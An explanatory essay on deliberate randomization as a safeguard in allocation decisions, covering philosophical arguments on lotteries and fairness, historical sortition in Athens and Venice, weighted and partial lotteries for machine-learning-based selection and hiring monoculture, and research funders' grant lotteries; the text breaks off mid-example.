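# Deliberate randomization as a safeguard in AI-mediated allocation and oversight

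## What is deliberate randomization, and what can it protect against?

Deliberate randomization means intentionally using a chance device with known probabilities to settle part of a decision. The device can be a coin, an urn of numbered balls or a computer program. American courts find their jurors this way, and governments have drafted soldiers, divided land among settlers and handed out public housing by lot. In all these cases, someone still makes an intentional choice to let a non-intentional mechanism decide. Elster (1987) makes this point in *Taming Chance*, borrowing it from Thomas Gataker, an English clergyman who wrote a treatise on lots in 1619.

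Deliberate randomization is an old practice that now applies to decisions made with statistical and AI models. These models score applicants, match reviewers to papers and pick tax returns for audit. A decision is AI-mediated if a model scores, ranks, matches, selects or checks as part of it. A fixed model usually gives the same answer to the same inputs. This consistency is useful, but it becomes a problem when somebody learns how to game the rule or when the same people lose every time. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that researchers on algorithmic fairness have neglected randomization, and that fair allocation by machine learning often requires it.

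People usually want a random draw as a safeguard because they fear manipulation or capture. Manipulation means changing one's inputs or behaviour to get a better outcome from a rule without deserving it. Capture is an interested party's lasting influence over the person or body that is supposed to decide or check impartially.

### Where chance can enter

Elster reports that Louisiana's judiciary commission recommended disciplining a Baton Rouge city judge who appeared to decide cases by tossing coins. Courts draw jurors at random without facing discipline. The two practices differ because a coin toss determines the outcome of a case, while a jury draw determines who decides it. A random draw can also determine what gets checked.

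Israel's public housing scheme, as Elster described it in 1987, used chance to allocate homes among families with comparable needs. Officials ranked applicants on points for dependents, present housing and other circumstances. Families with many points entered draws for the best homes, and families with fewer points entered draws for less attractive ones. A lottery can also give people different odds. West German medical schools used a weighted lottery, in which each applicant's probability of admission was proportional to a points score.

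Random assignment means choosing by lot who decides a case. Elster's example is a Norwegian local court with three judges, each of whom held three or four of the digits from 0 to 9. The clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and each case went to the judge who held its last digit. Luck determined only which judge took the case, and that judge then heard the evidence and gave reasons in the ordinary way.

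Suppose a tax office receives 100,000 returns and has staff for 500 audits. A program picks 500 returns at random, so each has a 1 in 200 chance of being audited. The auditor applies the tax code to these returns exactly as to any other, and an honest taxpayer who is audited loses some time but no money. Random audits like this are usually meant to deter cheating, because nobody can be sure they won't be audited. Under risk-based targeting, the office would instead audit the 500 returns that a model scores as most likely to be wrong, or as wrong by the largest amounts.

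### What a draw can do

When two people have equally good claims to something that can't be divided, any further reason for preferring one of them is irrelevant. Picking the tallest or best-looking person, a suggestion Elster considers, would give another advantage to people who already tend to earn more. A draw treats equal claims equally. Peter Stone, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, applies this reasoning to Irish university entry, which is based on exam points. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* column, he asks how confident anyone can be that a student with 415 points is much worse than one with 420. The philosopher John Broome goes further and holds that weaker claims also deserve some chance.

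A draw also makes a rule unpredictable. People can learn how to exploit any fixed rule. Men have maimed themselves to escape military service, and if medical schools give credit for work experience, some applicants will spend years collecting it. Elster would accept a lottery in such cases even when a good criterion is available. A draft board might believe that only physical fitness matters and still draw lots, so that nobody gains by injuring himself. But the same uncertainty also removes the reward for useful effort, such as training for a post. Elster points out that a funder who gave out grants at random could not count on the same pool of applicants.

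Randomization can also protect against corrupt links between an interested party and the decider. An official may play favourites, an applicant may bribe or threaten the official, or an outsider may pay off whoever gets the post. A random draw blocks the favouritism directly and prevents a briber from knowing whom to pay. The protection against bribery lasts only until the winner's name is known. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, therefore require that the people chosen take up their duties at once and that somebody sequester them or control who can reach them, so that a briber can't simply wait for the result.

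The last use of a draw is to produce unbiased data. A college that admits only its top scorers never learns how the others would have done, so it cannot tell from its records how good its admissions test is. A model trained on those records lacks the same information. In the interview, Stone passes on a challenge from the psychologist Barry Schwartz to admit 90 per cent of students in the traditional way and 10 per cent at random from everyone above a baseline, then compare the two groups after ten years. Medical researchers randomize for a related reason. An experimenter who picks the patients for a new treatment may pick the healthier ones without noticing. *Scarce Resource Allocations* applies the concern to whole markets, since employers or lenders who all keep choosing the same candidates stop learning about anyone else.

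These uses do not all need the same quality of randomness, as Elster shows with juries. If jury service is a privilege that should be equally open to every citizen, each must have an equal chance of being drawn. If the aim is only to stop bribery, the result just has to be unpredictable, so a biased draw is good enough as long as nobody knows which way it is biased. For data, the chances can be unequal, but the analyst must know what they were in order to correct for them.

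### Keeping reasons out

In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Stone argues that one property of lotteries explains all of this. A lottery picks among options without regard to any reason for or against them, so no reason can affect the pick, including prejudice, friendship, money and fear. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect of lotteries. He concludes that an institution has grounds to use a lottery when bad reasons might otherwise influence its decision.

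Delannoi and colleagues separate such "strong" uses from "weak" ones, where the lack of reasons does no harm but contributes nothing. Rolling a die because it is quick and cheap is a weak use, which they compare to using a knife as a paperweight.

Random selection also keeps out good reasons. Elster gives the example of a teacher who correctly marks the papers of a class of fifty and then lowers one A in ten to a B, picked at random, so that the students with real Bs can feel better about themselves. Nobody would accept this, because the correct marks already exist. Fourteenth-century Florence filled its government every two months by drawing names from bags of approved candidates. Leonardo Bruni, writing early in the next century, granted that the draws had ended the struggles over elections, but complained that they put unworthy men in office and that citizens who never had to risk their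 reputations in a contest lost a motive to behave well.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Luck of the Draw*, Stone holds that a lottery is proper when the bad reasons it keeps out of a decision outweigh the good ones. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires estimating how much bad reasons now sway the decision, and a corrupt or biased office keeps no record of that. Elster's version of the trade-off may be easier to use. Compared with letting officials form lasting local ties, lotteries and rapid rotation make the worst outcomes less bad and the best outcomes less good. This suited the Florentines, who had good reason to distrust each other, but a country that can count on some public spirit in its officials loses more by it. Many schemes reduce the trade-off by applying good reasons first, as the Israeli points system did, and drawing lots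 only among people whom those reasons cannot separate.

Not everyone accepts that Stone has found a general theory. Hubertus Buchstein, a political theorist at Greifswald, prefers a list of separate benefits. The Notre Dame reviewer objects more specifically that Stone conflates the demand that the chooser favour nobody with the demand that everyone have the same probability. If one ball in an urn is slightly more likely to come up and nobody knows it, the urn keeps out prejudice as well as a perfect one does, but the chances are unequal. Stone's account seems to need nothing more than this to explain protection against bribery and favouritism, but it needs equal odds as an extra premise to explain how a lottery honours equal claims.

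### Deliberate and accidental chance

Many decisions involve unintended luck. An applicant may meet an official on a bad day. Luck can also affect a model's decisions, because training commonly involves random steps. A computer generates these from a seed, the starting value for a reproducible sequence of random-looking numbers. Two models trained on the same records with different seeds can be about equally accurate overall but disagree about a borderline applicant. Retraining on newer records can change the decision about that applicant again.

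Such a system is at best a bad lottery, because nobody chose the odds and nobody can state them. Bad reasons may also influence who gets lucky, since an official may lose patience faster with some surnames than with others. Even a sincere attempt to be haphazard tends to leave a pattern. Elster mentions university examiners who spread their questions over different topics from year to year, which attentive students could in theory exploit. With a model, the accident also happens once and then persists. An unlucky applicant who resubmits the same file gets the same rejection, and so does everyone with a similar file. A person who controls the training could also rerun it until a favoured candidate came out on top.

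Accounts differ on how much the losers of a draw can demand. Elster holds that fairness depends on people believing the device is unbiased, and that it may be enough if all outcomes are equally likely as far as anyone knows. Spiekermann, in *Good reasons for losers*, goes further and holds that it should be possible to tell a loser truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. An ordinary lottery meets this standard, but many procedures that are random only in the sense that nobody knew the answer do not. It is doubtful that a trained model meets it, because the answer is already fixed by the time the applicant applies.

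The probabilities in a random selection can be known without being equal. Organizers of citizens' assemblies, which bring randomly selected members of the public together to weigh in on a policy issue, impose quotas so that the panel resembles the population. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) considers how to make people's chances as equal as the quotas allow. An attempt to randomize can also fail. In the American draft lottery of 1940, which used serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. By chance, that would happen less than once in 10⁴⁰ tries.

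### Athens and Venice

Athens drew 6,000 jurors a year by lot from those who volunteered. At first each juror belonged to one court for the whole year, which gave a rich litigant months to find jurors to bribe. Later, probably because of trouble with corrupt juries, the city divided the 6,000 into panels and drew lots each morning to decide which panel sat in which court. Later still, it assigned jurors one by one. Elster suspects that this last change had more to do with getting an odd number of votes than with preventing corruption.

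The Athenians made such draws with a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots and a tube along the side. Officials put citizens' name tokens into the slots at random, with a separate column for each tribe. The tube released coloured dice one at a time, and each die accepted or rejected a whole row, so every accepted row selected one man from each tribe. Each tribe included people from the city, the coast and inland areas. *Why lot* (2017) interprets the lot, together with short terms and term limits, as a way to prevent faction by keeping personal and group ties from becoming entrenched.

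Venice used lots to help choose its head of state, the doge, from 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) describes the ten rounds. Thirty members of the Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs, were drawn by lot, and then nine of those thirty. The nine elected forty men, who were cut by lot to twelve. The twelve elected twenty-five, who were cut by lot to nine. Those nine elected forty-five, who were cut by lot to eleven. The eleven elected the forty-one men who chose the doge, with twenty-five votes needed. No family could have two members on the same committee.

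Two rival groups of noble houses often fought over the office of doge, and the lots meant that neither could know whom to bribe. Serious scandals were rare, and most of them came in the Republic's declining years. The lots were only part of the reason, because Venice also made campaigning a crime and shut the electors in a wing of the palace with the windows boarded over. The procedure did not open the office to outsiders. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, count 75 doges under these rules, 70 of them from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297.

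Mowbray and Gollmann also calculate how well the procedure resists bribery, assuming that the voters form two blocs. Under a plain majority vote, a briber who buys 60 per cent of a large electorate is certain to win. Under the Venetian rules, his chance falls to about two in three, according to their formula. But the chance of a briber who buys only 40 per cent rises from zero to about one in three.

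The weakest point was the person who drew the balls from the urn. An oligarch did this until 1328, when Venice gave the job to a boy, presumably because people realized the oligarch might cheat. The youngest member of the inner council prayed at St Mark's on election day and took the first boy he saw afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann observe that, since everyone knew the time and place, a faction could have trained a boy to draw in its favour and sent him past at the right moment. They suggest that Venice should have chosen the meeting place at the last minute, and by a method that relied on more than one oligarch.

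## When is a lottery fairer than picking the highest scores?

The Venetians drew lots because they distrusted each other. But a lottery may be fairer than a ranking even when everyone is honest and the scores are accurate. John Broome argued this in his 1990 paper *Fairness*, and some researchers who want to randomize the decisions of machine-learning models now build on his argument.

### Broome's argument and Hooker's objection

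In Broome's theory of fairness, a person has a claim to a good when somebody owes it to her, for example because she needs it, deserves it or has a contract for it. If one of two patients is a surgeon who will go on to save lives, that is a reason to treat the surgeon first, but that doesn't give the surgeon a stronger claim. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Two people with equal claims to a cake should get half each. A kidney can't be divided, but a coin toss can give two patients with equal claims the same chance of getting it.

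Hooker's critique *Fairness* (2005) discusses Broome's example of a mission so dangerous that whoever goes will probably die. One soldier has special talents that make her more likely than the others to succeed, but no more likely to survive. Broome thinks all the soldiers have an equal claim to stay behind, so fairness calls for a lottery that gives each the same chance of being sent. He accepts that the success of the mission may matter more than fairness.

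Broome then extends the argument to unequal claims. If two equally hungry people should each have a 50 per cent chance of getting some food, he finds it implausible that one of them should have no chance once that person is very slightly less hungry. That person's chance should fall only a little, which leads to a lottery weighted by the strength of claims.

Hooker objects that a weighted lottery may let a weak claim beat a very strong one. Suppose one patient needs a dose of medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life is about a thousand times more important than a finger, the lottery gives the first patient a 999 in 1,000 chance and the second a 1 in 1,000 chance. Hooker doesn't see how it could be right to take even that risk. If one person deserves something four times as much as another, he thinks it is completely fair to give it to her without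 a lottery. He accepts lotteries between equal claims, but for a simpler reason, which is that equal chances are the best substitute when equal outcomes are impossible or would require too great a sacrifice.

Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, replies that Broome's theory doesn't require the finger lottery. Giving the good directly to the person with the stronger claim is unfair to the other person, whose chance drops to zero. A lottery risks a different unfairness, because the weaker claim may win. If the claims are 51 to 49, the first unfairness is large and the second is small, so Piller would hold a lottery. If they are 90 to 10, the first is small and the second is large, so he would not. He also quotes Broome's own summary, which recommends lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal".

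This answers Hooker's example, but it leaves open how close two claims have to be for a lottery to be fairer. Piller admits that deciding that takes a separate ethical judgement. Hooker would still disagree about 51 and 49. The disagreement matters less when the numbers come from a model, since its scores are rarely precise enough to distinguish a 51 from a 49. If two claims are equal as far as anybody can tell, Hooker's own reason for equal chances seems to apply.

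### Can a chance satisfy a claim?

When a coin toss decides which of two patients gets a kidney, the loser may ask what good the toss did her. Broome wrote that a chance gives people "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". David Wasserman makes fun of this kind of idea in the title of his paper *Let them Eat Chances* (1996). Equality by Lot (2017), a blog about lotteries, quotes him as saying that if an expectation is a good, we should also ask whether it gains value the longer somebody holds it. Wasserman still thinks lotteries can show that an institution is treating the candidates impartially and with respect.

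Henning's *From Choice to Chance?* develops the sceptical argument with an example in which several hungry people want one can of food. An official could give everyone a can opener and then decide who gets the can, or give the can and a single opener to the same person. Under the first procedure, having an opener is better than not having one. But that is no reason to prefer the first procedure to the second, and it would be cruel to offer the losers their can openers as consolation.

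In Henning's other example, a rescuer who can save only one of two people will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a piece of paper. If you are one of the two and have no idea whose name it is, your prospect of survival is 50 per cent either way, so it would make no sense to pay for the coin toss. Henning concludes that people who treat the chance as an extra benefit, on top of the prospect of survival, are counting the same thing twice.

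Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, argued that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, because almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning agrees about the preference but thinks it shows only that people want the good itself. Piller's better reply is that Broome's argument doesn't require chances to be worth anything to the loser. Fairness requires equal treatment, and giving two people the same chance is one way of treating them equally. On this reading, a lottery partly satisfies the demands of fairness but does nothing to satisfy the loser's claim. An institution that holds a lottery shouldn't tell the losers that their chance was compensation.

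A model's ranking is like the piece of paper, since applicants don't know what is on it. But Henning's example assumes you have no reason to think the other name is more likely. Many applicants do have such a reason, because they suspect the model is biased against people like them. Saunders gives this kind of suspicion as a reason to hold a deliberate lottery instead of relying on a "natural" one.

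### Turning scores into odds

Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson turn Broome's theory into a procedure in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They represent each person's claim as a number between 0 and 1 and set two conditions:

1. A person with a stronger claim must have a greater chance than a person with a weaker one.
2. Everyone with a claim above zero must have some chance.

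Picking the highest scores breaks both conditions. It breaks the first because it treats everyone below the cutoff alike. An unweighted lottery also breaks the first, because it gives everyone the same chance.

An iterative weighted draw satisfies both. A program draws the winners one at a time, and in each round a person's chance is her claim divided by the sum of all the claims still in the draw:

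$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The program then removes the winner, recalculates the chances and draws again until it has filled every place.

Suppose five people apply for two places. Their claims add up to 3, so Ana, whose claim is 0.90, has a 30 per cent chance of winning the first round. If she wins, the remaining claims add up to 2.1, and Ben's chance rises from 25 per cent to about 36 per cent in the second round. The table shows everyone's overall chance of getting a place.

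| Applicant | Claim | Highest scores | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Ben | 0.75 | 100% | 49% | 56% |
| Cara | 0.60 | 0% | 41% | 44% |
| Dev | 0.45 | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Eva | 0.30 | 0% | 22% | 0% |

Within each round, the draw is exactly proportional to the strength of the claims, but the overall chances are not. Ana's claim is three times as strong as Eva's, but her overall chance is only about two and a half times as large because she can't win twice.

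The last column shows Jain and colleagues' answer to Hooker. They restate his objection with two kidney patients, one with a 99 per cent chance of survival and the other with a 1 per cent chance, and conclude that some claims are too strong or too weak to put in a draw. Their partial lottery gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and fills the rest by a weighted draw among those closest to the cutoff. Here Ana gets the first place outright, and Ben and Cara enter a draw for the second. Research funders use similar designs to award grants.

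If each person's claim is also their probability of doing well, picking Ana and Ben gives an expected success rate of 82.5 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the weighted lottery and 79 per cent for the partial lottery. The expected quality lost by not following the best available score is therefore about 16 percentage points for the full lottery and 3 for the partial one. But the partial lottery loses less because it still gives Dev and Eva no chance of being picked.

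### What randomization costs

Jain and colleagues measure utility from the decision-maker's point of view, as the share of selected people who turn out to be what the decision-maker wanted, such as interviewees whom a company goes on to hire. They chose this measure because it is the least favourable to randomization. It ignores claims based on need or entitlement and puts no value on giving people a chance. Anyone who cares about those things should regard the real loss of utility from randomizing as smaller than the reported figures.

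Their main measure of the benefit is the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people rejected by every one of several decision-makers. They simulated 1,000 people with various distributions of claims and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Each decision-maker saw everybody's claims with a little random error and could select a quarter of the people. In one case, claims followed a bell curve, and each decision-maker gave half its places to the strongest candidates and drew lots for the other half among people near the cutoff, with two candidates for each place. This lowered expected utility by 2 per cent and, with more than two decision-makers, cut the systemic exclusion rate by over 20 per cent.

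The simulation favourably assumes that every decision-maker knows the true claims almost exactly. The loss from randomizing grew disproportionately as decision-makers randomized more, and it was larger when places were scarcer. The benefit also depends on many people with similar claims competing for few places.

Real models have much less information to predict from. In the New Adult Census data, used to test predictions of income, 95 per cent of people have recorded characteristics that occur among both high and low earners. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested their methods on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The task was to choose, for job-search help and training, people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. The researchers used the records of 78,294 people who had received no assistance, 44 per cent of whom stayed unemployed that long. Among the quarter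 with the highest predictions, the figure was about 63 per cent, so the standard method still picked the wrong person more than a third of the time.

One way to randomize is to hold a weighted draw near the cutoff. In one tested version, everyone above the 87.5th percentile got a place, and people between the 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles entered a draw for the remaining places. This lowered utility by only 0.8 per cent.

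The second draw uses variance, or how much a person's result changes when the model is trained on different data. The researchers trained eleven models, each on half of the training data. People whom all eleven selected got a place, and those whom only some selected entered a draw, with odds based on how many models selected them. The table shows the percentage of selected people who stayed unemployed for a year. To make the comparison fair, both draws randomized the same shares of places and people.

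| Type of model | People selected | Places drawn by lot | Highest scores | Draw near cutoff | Draw by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25% | 14% | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Random forest | 25% | 32% | 64.3 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Decision tree | 25% | 74% | 62.9 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 26% | 69.3 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Random forest | 10% | 57% | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
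| Decision tree | 10% | 97% | 69.5 | 68.3 | 64.6 |

Using variance usually reduced performance slightly less, and for decision trees at a 25 per cent selection rate it reduced performance much less. The last row is an exception because decision trees change a lot when the training data change, so hardly anyone was selected by all eleven models and nearly every place went into the draw. This matters because the most effective Swiss programmes had room for less than 5 per cent of people. An office with few places should check how stable its model is before using this method.

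Jain and colleagues also tried an unweighted draw among outliers, people who were unlike most of those in the training data. The draw affected only 1 to 3 per cent of places and reduced performance slightly more than a draw near the cutoff.

All of these figures assume that the risk of long-term unemployment is the right criterion. A person can be very likely to stay unemployed and still gain nothing from a training course, and the success rate doesn't measure this. In a related argument for lotteries, the researchers say that when a model's predictions are this uncertain, some of the utility a lottery appears to give up may never have existed.

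### When everyone uses the same model

If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, she can apply to others, but this helps much less if they use the same model. Jain and colleagues cite a figure that more than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use hiring tools from a single vendor, HireVue. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

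When many firms rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can hurt employers too, because firms that all adopt the same algorithm can make worse hires overall even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision by one firm may not wrong anybody, but that repeating it across a sector can shut a person out of a large part of life. That same year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed the systemic exclusion rate to measure the problem.

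If three employers each have two places for the five applicants and use the same ranking, all three choose Ana and Ben. The systemic exclusion rate is 60 per cent, and it would be the same with thirty employers. If each of the three employers runs its own weighted lottery, the expected rate falls to 24 per cent. With partial lotteries, it falls only to 45 per cent, because no employer ever selects Dev or Eva.

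The draws have to be independent for this to work. If the vendor ran one draw and sent the result to all three employers, or used the same seed each time, they would all reject the same three people again. A vendor could make this mistake without any employer noticing, because each employer's own lottery would look fair.

Exclusion can also build up over time. Jain and colleagues give the example of hospitals that allocate treatment by life expectancy, which depends on past access to treatment. A person who loses the first allocation has a weaker claim in the second. Randomizing the early decisions can break this pattern if many people start with similar claims and winning brings a large enough advantage.

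*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models and found that they were strongly correlated. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different companies.

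The study then simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank résumés and interviews the top quarter. If every firm had the same ranking, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. If the rankings were random and independent, that share would be 0.75ⁿ for *n* firms, or about 24 per cent for five firms and 6 per cent for ten. The share of applicants rejected by every firm was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when they picked models at random. The simulation doesn't account for how well applicants fit the jobs, and some applicants rejected by every firm may be unsuitable for all of them.

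An average rate can also hide differences between groups. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal systemic exclusion rates in hiring. A weighted lottery doesn't remove this inequality by itself, because if every model scores one group too low, its members get poor odds in every draw.

### Randomization or a diversity of models?

Employers could also reduce systemic exclusion by using different models, and none would have to pass over the candidate it thinks is best. But employers have little reason to pick an unusual model for the sake of applicants they reject. They are more likely to buy the latest and most accurate one, which is the case where *Correlated Errors* found somewhat more exclusion. Models from different brands may also be less diverse than they appear.

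An employer can randomize without knowing which models other employers use, and randomizing works even if they all use the same one. It also gives applicants another chance when they reapply.

Both remedies face the objection that they only change who loses. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* examines an argument by Creel that people who are systemically excluded could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it to other people. Suppose ten employers have one vacancy each and 100 people apply to all ten. Ninety people will end up without a job whether the employers use one model, ten models or a lottery. But if each employer interviews 25 people, the 250 interviews are enough for everyone to get at least one. Creel is writing about this stage, and defines a chance as a score that guarantees consideration by a human.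 For job offers, a lottery can still stop the same people from losing every year, but it can't reduce the number who lose in any one year.

Which remedy is better depends on the kind of mistake. For close calls, I expect separate draws near the cutoff to be more reliable than a diversity of models, because the draws are independent by design and usually sacrifice little accuracy. But a partial lottery doesn't help someone like the man with the mental health condition if the model puts him far below the cutoff. A full weighted lottery would give him a chance but sacrifice much more accuracy, while a different model might score him correctly.

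Employers could combine the two by adapting the variance method. The eleven models in the Swiss test learned from the same records, so they probably made mostly the same errors. If the votes came from models trained on different data, an applicant whom one model rated highly would enter the draw even if the others rejected her. An applicant whom every model wrongly rejected would still have no chance unless a person read her application.

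## How are partial lotteries designed, and what have funders learned from them?

In the five-applicant example, the partial lottery gave Ana a place outright, and Ben and Cara drew lots for the other. Somebody had to decide that Cara was close enough to the cutoff to enter the draw and that Dev was not. Research funders have made such decisions since 2013, when the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to award grants by lot.

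Funders use lotteries partly because reviewers disagree so much about the same proposal. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) cites a Finnish study in which two expert panels assessed the same proposals. The panels' agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites an estimate that reliably detecting small differences in average scores would take at least 100 reviewers per proposal.

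### Who enters the draw?

The simplest design uses one threshold, as in New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for unconventional health research. Three panel members read a short anonymous application and vote on whether the idea is viable and potentially transformative. Any application with at least two yes votes enters the draw. A spreadsheet gives each one a random number, and the funder awards grants in ascending order until the money runs out (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020, *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*).

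The three-tier rule adds an upper threshold:

1. The funder accepts every proposal above the upper threshold.
2. It rejects every proposal below the lower threshold.
3. It draws lots for the remaining grants among the proposals in between, which all have the same chance.

Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC, 2025) introduced a scheme of this kind in 2023, with a draw among the proposals just below its top band. Both designs assume that scores are good enough to sort proposals into groups but too rough to rank the ones entered in the draw. If a scheme has only a lower threshold, an outstanding proposal can lose to one that barely passed.

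The Swiss National Science Foundation's method uses statistics to decide which proposals are too close to call. Panel members score proposals from 1 to 6, and a model splits each score into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \bar{y} + \theta_i + \lambda_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer *j* gives proposal *i*, $\bar{y}$ is the average of all scores, $\theta_i$ is how much better or worse than average the proposal really is, $\lambda_{ij}$ reflects how generous or strict the reviewer is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The method then has four steps:

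1. From the scores, the model estimates the probability that each proposal is better than each of the others.
2. These probabilities give every proposal an expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is at least as good. If A has a 20 per cent chance of being worse than B and a 10 per cent chance of being worse than C, its expected rank is 1.3.
3. The funder sorts the proposals by expected rank and draws a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford.
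4. Each expected rank has a 50 per cent credible interval, a range that has an even chance of containing the true rank according to the model. The funder accepts proposals whose whole interval is on the good side of the line, rejects those whose whole interval is on the bad side, and draws lots among the rest.

Heyard and colleagues applied this method to the scores from a fellowship round in February 2020. The medicine panel discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method would have accepted five, rejected five and drawn two winners from the other four. It would have led to a similar draw for science and engineering, but none for the humanities, social sciences or biology.

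The draws were small by design. Heyard and colleagues call the 50 per cent interval a political choice, made because lotteries are controversial. Wider intervals would cross the funding line more often and put more people in the draw.

The Swiss model assumes much more about scores than the three-tier rule does. It treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 5 to 6 and assumes that errors follow a bell curve. In simulations where the true order was known, it ranked proposals more accurately than simple averages did, with a mean squared error of 3.7 instead of 4.3. However, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a funder who fully trusts such a model can always do at least as well without a lottery, because the expected quality of a draw is an average over its possible results and can't be higher than the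 best of them. A funder who uses the Swiss model and still draws lots therefore needs another reason, such as fairness or doubts about the model.

### Planning for the worst case

Goldberg and colleagues' own method, MERIT, is for funders with such doubts. It starts with a range of possible quality for each proposal, such as the range from the lowest to the highest reviewer's score, or the range of predictions from several statistical models. If one proposal's range is entirely above another's, MERIT treats the first as better. If the ranges overlap, either proposal could be better, however much they overlap. MERIT therefore doesn't need to assume that the steps on the scoring scale are equal, but it relies on the ranges being right.

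Suppose a funder can award *k* grants and wants as many as possible to go to the *k* best proposals. Many rankings may be consistent with the ranges. MERIT picks the chances that give the best expected result under the least favourable of these rankings:

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{i} p_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\sigma(i)\le k\}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that proposal *i* wins, the chances add up to *k*, and $\sigma(i)$ is the proposal's place in a possible ranking. The sum counts only proposals that are truly among the best *k*. A final adjustment ensures that a proposal never wins while a clearly better one loses, a property Goldberg and colleagues call ex post validity.

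In one example, proposal 1 is clearly better than proposals 3 and 4, but the ranges of every other pair overlap. With one grant, the best proposal could be 1 or 2, so each gets a one in two chance. With two grants, proposal 1 is certain to be among the best two, so it is funded outright. The other top-two proposal could be 2, 3 or 4, so each of those gets a one in three chance. Adding a second grant therefore lowers proposal 2's chance of funding from one in two to one in three.

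The Swiss rule has the same flaw. Goldberg and colleagues applied it to Swiss reviews from 2020 and found that some proposals' chances of funding fell from 75 to 52 per cent when the number of grants rose from 89 to 90. They prove that no method can both always avoid this flaw and give the best worst-case result.

In simulations based on the Swiss model, Goldberg and colleagues found that MERIT picked about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss rule did. Under the least favourable ranking, its share of the best proposals was up to 19 percentage points higher, as expected, because MERIT is designed to maximize that worst-case share.

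How a funder calculates the ranges can matter more than which of these methods it uses. With ranges from the Swiss model, both methods put about 4 per cent of the 353 Swiss proposals into a draw. When Goldberg and colleagues instead used ranges that allowed any missing review to take any score on the scale, both methods put 27 per cent into the draw.

### What one reviewer's point can do

A partial lottery is supposed to make small differences in scores matter less. It does so among the proposals in the draw, but it also creates new cutoffs between the draw and outright funding or rejection. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which eight proposals compete for two grants. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two enter a draw for the other grant. If a reviewer gives the fourth-best proposal one more point,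 it joins the draw. Its chance of funding jumps from zero to one in three, and the chances of the other two fall from one in two to one in three.

Goldberg and colleagues measured how large such jumps can be with real reviews by testing every possible one-point change to a single review. Two of their datasets came from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, for which they simulated choosing talks from the accepted papers. The table shows the largest change in one applicant's chance of selection, in percentage points, when one applicant in ten is selected.

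| Reviews | MERIT | Swiss rule |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 31 | 53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 32 | 63 |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | 47 | 92 |

These are the worst cases, and most one-point changes would have a smaller effect. The result also depends on how many applicants are selected. When a third were selected, the largest jump under MERIT was 0.1 points at ICLR and 85 points at NeurIPS. The test calculated each range by leaving out one reviewer at a time. The Swiss foundation calculates its ranges differently, so the figure of 92 doesn't describe its actual draws.

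Such jumps still weaken a lottery as a safeguard. A reviewer who wants to help a friend may only have to move the friend's proposal across a cutoff for the draw. Panels could argue about who enters the draw instead of who gets the grant. The jump at each cutoff also conflicts with Broome's idea that a slightly weaker claim should have only a slightly smaller chance.

### The clipped linear lottery

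Goldberg and colleagues' solution is to let an applicant's chance rise in a straight line with the score until it reaches 100 per cent. It works as follows:

1. Put the reviews on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them, which gives applicant *i* a score $u_i$.
2. Choose a slope *w*, which sets how quickly chances rise with scores.
3. Give each applicant the chance $p_i = \min\{1, \max\{0, w u_i + b\}\}$, where *b* is a number that makes all the chances add up to the number of grants.
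4. Draw exactly that many winners with these chances.

In their example, four candidates compete for two awards, the slope is 2 and *b* is −0.6. The scores below fit that example.

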